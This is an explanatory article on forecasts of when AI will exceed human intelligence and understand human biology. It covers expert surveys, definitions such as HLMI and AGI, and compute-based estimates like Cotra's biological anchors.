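# Will AI surpass human intelligence and understand human biology better than people do? The forecasts and their evidence

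## What the two claims say

People often make two forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) together. The first is that machines will exceed human intelligence in nearly every field, within decades on older estimates and within a few years on many recent ones. The second is that machines will come to understand human biology better than people do, and that medicine will change as a result. People have attached dates to the claim about intelligence since the 1960s. The claim about biology is vaguer, and those who date it usually predict when cures will arrive, not when machines will reach that understanding.

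Most of the recent forecasts are about language models. A language model is a program that takes some text and computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. Repeating this step many times produces an answer, an essay or computer code. The model acquires its knowledge through training, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through a large network of adjustable numbers. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Further rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Nobody can simply read the resulting numbers to find out what a model can do, so researchers test it, often with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare models with each other and with people.

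### The claim about intelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and gave it as his opinion that someone would "more probable than not" build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but he also expected a very large artificial neural network that learns from positive and negative reinforcement, which roughly describes what developers now build.

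Later authors predicted later dates. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that a "singularity" would occur by 2045. He uses the term for a profound break in human capability once machine intelligence far exceeds all human intelligence combined. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel.

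Kurzweil's dates are sixteen years apart, but Good expected no such gap. He thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Forecasters still disagree about how long it would take to get from human level to far beyond it, and this remains one of their main disagreements.

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that "only a small number of years" remained before AI models surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks, NDTV reported. He gave no year. This is a lower standard than the one in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), which described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly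 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. He called it a country of geniuses in a datacenter. In New Delhi he used the same phrase for a set of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) "more capable than most humans at most things". AI could meet the New Delhi description and still fall far short of the 2024 one, so anyone checking the forecast later will have to decide which he meant.

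Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told an energy-industry conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that AI had mostly trailed the smartest scientists at the start of the year but "now it's mostly smarter than them", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. This is a company's statement about its own products, made at an event where OpenAI was announcing deals with the state oil producer and an Emirati technology group. Altman also said that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by running 10,000 agents for about four days. The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) reports that nobody could immediately verify this independently.

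Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, recalled that OpenAI had promoted its GPT-5 model in 2025 as having "PhD-level" intelligence and was mocked for it. He conceded that, after the year's results in mathematics, the label had come true "sort of". But even a striking proof would settle the question only for mathematics, and Altman's claim covers scientists in general.

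Other informed people held very different views in the same season. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quoted Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. It also quoted an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about wording, since Altman compared AI with scientists at what scientists do, while Mitchell was talking about everything people can do.

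### Three thresholds, and how a definition moves a date

In surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These tasks include plumbing and nursing as well as mathematics. A system that did them all better than people but cost more to run than a person's salary would not qualify.

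Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. This definition doesn't cover physical work, such as plumbing, or how much the AI costs. Definitions vary a good deal, and some people set the bar higher. Eric Xing, a founder of the AI-biology company GenBio, complained in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* about people who use "AGI" to mean a supreme intelligence far above that of humans and then say it is half a year away.

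Those people are describing something closer to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has organised a petition to halt work on superintelligence, uses nearly the same definition. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an older name for the same idea.

These three milestones could be reached in an unexpected order. A system might reason better than every living scientist and still fall short of HLMI because robots lack the dexterity for some manual work.

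The word "singularity" is the clearest case of a forecast's date depending on a definition. According to an article from the University of Sydney, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Kurzweil's version also involves an unmistakable break, which he dates to 2045. Altman announced in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but Fortune (2026) explained that he means a gentler transformation, which begins while people are still in control and daily life still feels normal, so each new capability can count as another sign of it. Because their definitions differ, Kurzweil and Altman could give dates nineteen years apart even if they agreed about every machine now running.

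### The claim about biology

Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, made this claim at a technology conference in October 2019. "Human biology is too complicated for humans," he said, but not for machines. He said that people have a finite capacity to learn and so become narrower and narrower specialists. He expected machines to equal humans within ten years, according to Mind Matters' *Machines Will Soon Know Better Than Your Doctor* (2019).

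He explained his reasoning more fully in an interview within the following year. He argued that the body involves more interacting detail than a person can hold in mind, but that a machine can take in that detail at scale and so might learn a model of biology too complicated for any human to write down. He still posed this conclusion as a question, and his timescale was now looser. Mind Matters' *Top Tech Analyst* paraphrased him as suggesting 20 to 30 years before AI rivals the human intellect. Around 2023 he was surer, telling the magazine Worth that biology would probably always be too complicated for humans, but "it's not going to be too complicated for these machines".

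This is partly right, since a computer can follow thousands of genes at once and no biologist can. But it doesn't follow that a computer that can handle more detail will understand the whole, and a larger memory doesn't help with a process in the cell that nobody has measured. The neuroscientist David Linden raised a related objection to Kurzweil's 2005 book, that it confused collecting biological data with gaining insight. He argued that the data may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

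Critics at the 2019 conference attacked Mundie's evidence, which relied on victories at games such as Go. George Gilder, the conference's host, got him to concede that the machines he cited had not shown creativity "per se". The mathematician Bill Dembski raised the "file drawer problem", the worry that people show their successes and hide their failures. Mind Matters, which reported the exchange, belongs to a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism", so it had reason to give the sceptics coverage. The sceptics' point about games still has some force, because Go has strict rules and a clear winner, and medicine often has neither.

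Mundie's claim does not depend on the one about general intelligence. He told his interviewer that he did not need to know whether a machine would ever have "true general intellect", as long as one machine could master enough domains to solve the problem of health. A fairly narrow system might do that. Conversely, a machine far more intelligent than any biologist might still have to wait for cells to grow. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that the speed at which the physical world responds may limit powerful AI.

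The best-known dated predictions concern disease and ageing. In September 2026 Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026), whose headline omits the word "help". Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. Kurzweil forecasts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. He put it at 2030 in his 2024 book, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), and at 2032 in a later interview with the podcast network TWiT.

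Amodei gave the same figure of five to ten years in his 2024 essay, which argued that AI could make progress in biology perhaps ten times faster, but there he counted from the arrival of powerful AI. The two statements give the same dates only if powerful AI has already arrived or is about to.

### Four meanings of "understand"

Curing a disease is different from understanding the body, and "understand" can mean at least four different achievements. Some basic biology helps to distinguish them. A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a particular three-dimensional shape. Proteins perform most of a cell's tasks, from carrying oxygen to relaying signals. A gene is a stretch of DNA that typically contains the instructions for making a protein. In gene expression, the cell copies the gene into a related molecule, RNA, and usually makes the protein from the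 copy. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry almost the same genes and differ mainly in which ones they express.

Understanding biology better can mean **knowing more facts**. A language model trained on the medical literature can recall the reported variants of a gene or the side effects of an obscure drug across more specialities than any one doctor covers. Mundie's remark about ever narrower specialists is mostly about this kind of understanding.

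**Predicting outcomes** is harder, because the answer may not be in any book. The standard example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program that predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview between two executives in the Google group, credits it with solving a fifty-year-old challenge. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that people had worked out about 170,000 proteins and that AlphaFold then got 200 million "exactly correct". That is too strong, because nobody has measured most of the 200 million predicted shapes. AlphaFold is an enormous advance, but a researcher could have the right shape for every protein in a nerve cell and still not know why such cells die in Alzheimer's disease.

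Knowing that means being good at **explaining causes**, which is saying what produces what and what would have happened otherwise. Biologists can do this for sickle-cell disease. A single changed amino acid makes molecules of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, stick together after they release their oxygen. The clumps stiffen and bend the red cells, which then block small blood vessels. A program might identify the patients from patterns in their blood tests without representing any of these causes.

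The last is **being able to intervene**, which in medicine means being able to prevent, treat or cure a disease. Explaining a disease does not guarantee this. Researchers had traced sickle-cell disease to altered haemoglobin by the 1950s, but regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for it only in 2023. Doctors can also treat a disease without knowing exactly why the treatment works. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and scientists still argue about how it works.

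Mundie's remarks cover all four. He wanted a machine that could take in the detail of human biology, serve as a "simulation engine", show how disease involves connections across the whole body, and help to discover drugs. Success at one of these is some reason to hope for the next, but each needs its own evidence. A benchmark can test recall, but testing a prediction requires results that the system has not already seen, and testing a causal explanation usually requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause and observes what follows.

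The decisive evidence for a treatment comes from clinical trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests the benefit in large groups before regulators decide on approval. A drug designed by a computer has to go through the same trials, however quickly it was designed.

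## Asking experts for a date

The most common way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive is to ask the people who build AI. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has done this four times since 2016 in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The best-known result of each round is the year by which researchers as a group give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outdo people at every task. Analysts calculate that year from the researchers' answers, so it may not be one that any researcher named, and several of the analysts' choices affect the result.

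### How a group arrives at a year

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. It drew on two conferences up to 2022 and has drawn on five conferences and a journal since 2023. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation is deliberately vague (in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress") and that respondents receive payment, typically $50. She wants replies from researchers with no special interest in AI's dangers, and a letter that mentioned extinction might attract mostly worried researchers.

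The survey software then randomly assigns each respondent one of two question forms. On the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. On the fixed-years form, they estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Everyone is asked to assume that science continues undisrupted, so the answers exclude the possibility that a catastrophe stops the research.

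Either way, each person supplies three points on a graph of probability against time. The analysts then fit a smooth rising curve to the points. AI Impacts has used curves from the Gamma family, which have two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis. A program looks for the pair of numbers that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

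Once everyone has a curve, the analysts average the heights of the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the probability on the first person's curve at year t, F₂(t) the probability on the second person's, and so on for n people, then the group's probability is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline year is the one in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose that a survey has only two respondents, Anna and Ben, and that their curves pass exactly through these invented answers:

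| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Ben | 2045 | 2085 | 2145 |

In 2035 Anna's curve is at 50% and Ben's is still below 10%, so the average is below 30%. In 2045 Anna's 90% and Ben's 10% average to 50%, so the group's date is 2045, though neither of them gave that as their 50% date. Averaging their 50% dates, 2035 and 2085, would instead give 2060. Ben could move his 50% date from 2085 to 2285 without changing the group's date, as long as he kept 10% at 2045.

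Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. He found that the Gamma curves sometimes fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Still, replacing the Gamma curves with more flexible ones that passed through every point hardly changed the group's result.

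The choice of average mattered far more. Adamczewski preferred the median, which takes the middle probability for each year. If a third respondent, Cora, has a 50% date of 2060, the group's median date is also 2060. The mean gives an earlier date, because by 2060 Anna is above 90%, Cora is at 50% and Ben is above 10%, which averages more than 50%. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. No mathematical rule determines which average to use, so anyone who quotes a group date is relying on someone's choice.

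### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the HLMI dates. The last column shows answers to a separate question about when machines could do every occupation.

| Round | Respondents analysed | 50% year, HLMI | Years away | 50% year, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
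| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

For six years the HLMI date barely moved. It then fell by twelve years between 2022 and 2023, and by five more in the fourteen months to December 2024. (The abstract of the journal version of the 2023 paper describes the first fall as thirteen years, which would make the 2022 date 2060.)

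The obvious explanation for the drop in 2023 is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds, and researchers saw language models do things they had not expected so soon. However, AI Impacts also went from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the change could have come from asking different people. The change in venues can't explain the later five-year fall, because the December 2024 round used the same six.

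The single year also doesn't show how spread out the forecast is. In the 2023 round, the group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The respondents expected some narrower milestones much sooner. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one.

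The surveys hardly cover biology. The most relevant item is the date for surgeons, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, puts at 2053. Surgeons need manual skill as well as knowledge, so even this date is weak evidence about when machines might understand the body.

The 2016 round also covered what would follow HLMI. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it was likely or quite likely to be. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. So most of these researchers did not share Good's view that far-superhuman machines would follow almost at once.

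### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts' other milestone, "full automation of labor", is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. In the December 2024 answers, its 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the one for HLMI.

This is very hard to make sense of, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do all the tasks in every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it might well come earlier, since plenty of tasks aren't part of anybody's job. In the previous round, the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that this contrast "makes no sense", and he suspected that researchers were thinking more clearly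 when they answered about tasks.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts divided the respondents at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views, and the difference in their answers must come from the questions.

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest that differences in definition and wording may be part of it. One plausible reason is that "task" brings to mind something short and testable, such as translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind a person with colleagues and responsibilities. Another is that people read "full automation" as a forecast that employers will have replaced everybody. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt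 and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake. It describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, when the definition requires only that people could build the machines. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and RAND's researchers checked it. If specialists with time to check can misread the definition, respondents in the middle of a long questionnaire probably do so too.

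When asked in 2023 for the year at which the chance reaches 50%, the median respondent put HLMI 20 years away and full automation 70 years away. These figures come from the raw answers, before anyone fitted a curve to them. An average also hides a split in opinion on full automation. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the respondents formed two clusters, one nearly certain that it would have happened by then and the other nearly certain that it would not.

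Adamczewski proposed treating the two questions as attempts to measure the same thing and merging the answers. With median averaging, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than 2047, the date most people quote from the same survey. Merging is reasonable if the two wordings are equally good. If Mowshowitz is right that people think better about tasks, merging makes a decent forecast worse by mixing in a confused one. The data don't settle this, and Adamczewski claimed only moderate confidence in merging. He also found that the earlier HLMI date had received far more publicity than the later one.

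Forecasts for the same milestone vary with the form of the question. In 2023, researchers were randomly assigned to name either a year or a probability for HLMI. The median answer from those who named a year was a 50% chance within 20 years, or by about 2043. Those who named a probability gave only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or about 2063. AI Impacts blends the two forms into its headline figure, which stops either one from dominating but can't show which is closer to what researchers believe.

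### Other panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In spring 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

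The definition behind these dates is demanding. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates are also conditional on most panellists agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median chance of that was 80%. A conditional date sounds earlier than it is. If there is an 80% chance of arrival this century, and half of that falls before 2050, then the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The date at which it reaches 50% must be later still. (This is rough, because the two medians may belong to different people.)

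These dates are a little surprising because they are later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042. HLMI includes physical work, which should make it harder to reach, and the LEAP panellists answered over a year later, when AI systems were much stronger. The high bar of the 90th percentile may explain the difference. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, who may expect slower progress than AI researchers do. And if people are slow to concede that a machine has matched them, a milestone that depends on most panellists agreeing will come later than the capability itself.

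The same panel gave much earlier dates for programming. The median expert expected that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the public by 2037. So the experts expect about two decades between a machine that can usually complete a day's programming and one that beats top professionals at every desk job. Much of the disagreement about AGI dates is over whether that gap will be so long.

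LEAP also asked experts what share of US spending on newly approved drugs will go to AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the share at 50%, and the most pessimistic quarter put it at 10% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Drug spending is a poor measure of how well AI understands biology, but the range is a reasonable indication of how much specialists disagree about AI's role in medicine.

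Results like these are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute originally published a 23% chance that AI would make "rapid" progress by 2030. Its panellists had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. This is different because someone could be sure that the evidence will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after criticism, in which the blogger titotal seems to have played a large part. Wladawsky-Berger's summary still gives a 23% chance of rapid progress.

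Forecasters on Metaculus, a public website where anyone can post and revise a forecast, give much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts have fallen from around fifty years away to around five, even on questions whose conditions include robotics. The forecasters choose to take part, so they probably already follow AI closely. It is hard to tell from the dates alone whether that makes them better informed or more easily excited.

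The most recent poll, and one of the smallest, is by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer is therefore around 2029 to 2031.

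However, the 22.3% represents only 23 of 103 respondents. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and 44% of these respondents came from Europe. More than half (52.4%) thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the figure for superintelligence at 69.6%. The poll suggests that a substantial minority of researchers now think the milestone has been reached, at least on this definition. Presumably far fewer would agree under the institute's definition.

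### How far to trust the dates

For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After the analysts removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Grace replies that such rates are normal for a mailing of this size, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. A low rate skews the results only if those who answer think differently from those who don't. Grace found one such difference that affected the forecast dates in 2023. People who did their first degree in Asia answered less often than average and expected HLMI earlier, so a survey without that bias would have produced a somewhat earlier date.

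A more serious problem is that the companies that build the most advanced models have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts gets its addresses. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented. This too may make the date later than it would otherwise be, since leaders of these companies have predicted human-level AI for 2026 to 2029, by Wladawsky-Berger's account. Company researchers' answers would be useful because they see unreleased systems, but their careers and often their shares depend on rapid progress, which is a reason to discount what they say.

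AI Impacts published the December 2024 round in September 2026, 21 months later. The respondents had seen none of the systems released in between, so 2042 reflects what researchers believed at the end of 2024, and it would be a mistake to quote it as their current view.

Grace doesn't claim that the dates are very precise. She points out that individual predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined judgement could still be good. She also argues that governments will act on somebody's guess anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in the room.

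A stronger defence is that the direction in which the forecast dates move is more informative than the dates themselves. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so a wording that makes people answer twenty years too late presumably does so in every round, and the error cancels out when rounds are compared. Sarma and colleagues take this view. They estimate that framing alone can shift a date by ten to fifteen years, but note that surveys, prediction markets and calculations from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The shift also appears in the raw survey answers, before any curve fitting. In 2016 the median respondent gave full automation a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200. By 2023 these figures had fallen to 40, 70 and 100 years.

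This is a good argument, but the dates have not always moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022 the combined date for all occupations moved nearly three decades later, before it moved earlier again. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also report an older poll whose median respondent gave even odds that a machine could handle most human professions as well as a typical person by around 2040 to 2050. That is close to the latest AI Impacts date, though the comparison is loose because the older poll's definition was easier to meet. Still, that poll and the 2024 survey alone would not suggest that expectations had moved much in a decade. Sarma and colleagues also call the different methods independent, which seems too generous, because survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters read about the same new models in the same week, and often about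 each other's dates.

Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction are also odd, because researchers who could predict that their next answer would be earlier should give that earlier answer now. Two large shifts in a row toward earlier dates suggest that researchers have either been slow to adjust to the evidence or overreacted to news. The right date on today's evidence is probably earlier than 2042 if they have been slow, but it could easily be later if they have overreacted.

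## Calculating a date from computing power

Before 2023, most claims that human-level AI was a few decades away came from a calculation. If a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain to be equally intelligent, and the amount developers can afford keeps growing at a steady rate, then arithmetic gives the year in which they will have enough.

### The brain as a yardstick

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work, such as finding edges and detecting motion. He judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second. He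 expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. Kurzweil used a more cautious 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Near* and allowed extra years for the software, which is partly how he arrived at 2029.

Both figures describe how fast a fully developed brain runs, but an AI model also has to learn. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought Moravec went wrong by ignoring this training. The relevant quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

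A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. Multiplying the brain's speed by a billion gives a rough figure for the computation it has done by that age, 10²³ FLOP on Moravec's estimate and 10²⁵ on Kurzweil's. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The model wrote fluent paragraphs but fell far short of an adult's abilities. Either machines learn much less efficiently than children, or the brain does far more computation than Moravec thought.

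### Reading off the crossing date

For any guess at the requirement, the waiting time is

years to crossing = ln(required / current) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the largest training runs now use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fivefold every year. This is close to the historical rate, which Sarma and colleagues put at four- to sixfold a year since 2010. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give a doubling every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, or about 4 to 5.3 times a year.

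If human-level intelligence takes 10³⁰ FLOP, developers need 2,000 times the computing power they use now. If that power grows fivefold each year, they would reach this level in about 4.7 years (ln 2,000 / ln 5 = 7.6 / 1.61). If it takes 10³⁵ FLOP, they need 200 million times what they use now, which would take about 12 years at the same rate.

Getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 100,000 therefore moves the date by only seven years. At fivefold annual growth, each extra factor of ten adds about 1.4 years, so people who knew very little about the brain's computation could still hope to get a useful date. The growth rate matters much more. If training compute only doubled every year, the same two requirements would take 11 and 28 years to reach.

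Fivefold growth also becomes implausible if it continues for long. If a run costs $1 billion today and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $540 billion. The run of 10³⁵ FLOP would cost more than $7 quadrillion, dozens of times the yearly output of the world economy. So the formula's estimate of twelve years can be right only if much of the growth comes from something other than spending.

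### Biological anchors

The most influential calculation of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She released it in 2020 with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), in which she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning a model whose many copies would together change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. This definition is based on impact, so it doesn't quite match HLMI or AGI.

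Cotra weighted six estimates of the requirement by how plausible she found them. Each of these "biological anchors" is a different answer to the question of how much computation went into making a human mind. The figures below are from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks computing trends. The last column applies the formula above, with the same starting point and fivefold growth.

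| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 8 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 9 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 15 |
| Evolution: all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 20 |

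The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. That anchor also implied a substantial chance that a model trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative.

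Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural network anchors. For these, she multiplied the computation the brain does in a second by the number of examples a network of that size needs and the length of each example in seconds of experience. This length is the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research project might wait months. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium ones to about 12 days, and long ones to about 32 years. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report. The genome anchor uses the same method with a long horizon, but assumes that the model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

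All of these requirements are based on the algorithms of 2020. Cotra therefore projected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Epoch AI reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by the end of the century. Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050.

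Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her forecast to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Some of her reasons were corrections, such as having underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. The first reason she listed was that she had been imagining a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from forecasting a less demanding milestone.

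### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. Astral Codex Ten describes John Crox's 2025 comparison of her assumptions with what happened. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose later model added AI-driven research, both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Training compute alone grew about that fast. Cotra had assumed algorithmic efficiency would rise about 30% a year, but it tripled each year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

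The growth needed from 2020 was around twelve factors of ten. At 3.6 times a year, that takes about 22 years, until 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes under 12 years, until 2032. Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. This partly vindicates the method, though the faulty input is easier to find after several years of data have come in, and nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right.

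Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI. They measured how much computation later programs needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition program, achieved in 2012. By 2019 programs needed 44 times less, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower gains for transformative AI because nobody can yet measure progress towards it, whereas researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark.

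Later estimates are much higher and vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to the results of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimates a gain of about 60 times a year. It compares models' benchmark scores with their training compute to work out how much less computation later developers need to match a score someone else has already achieved.

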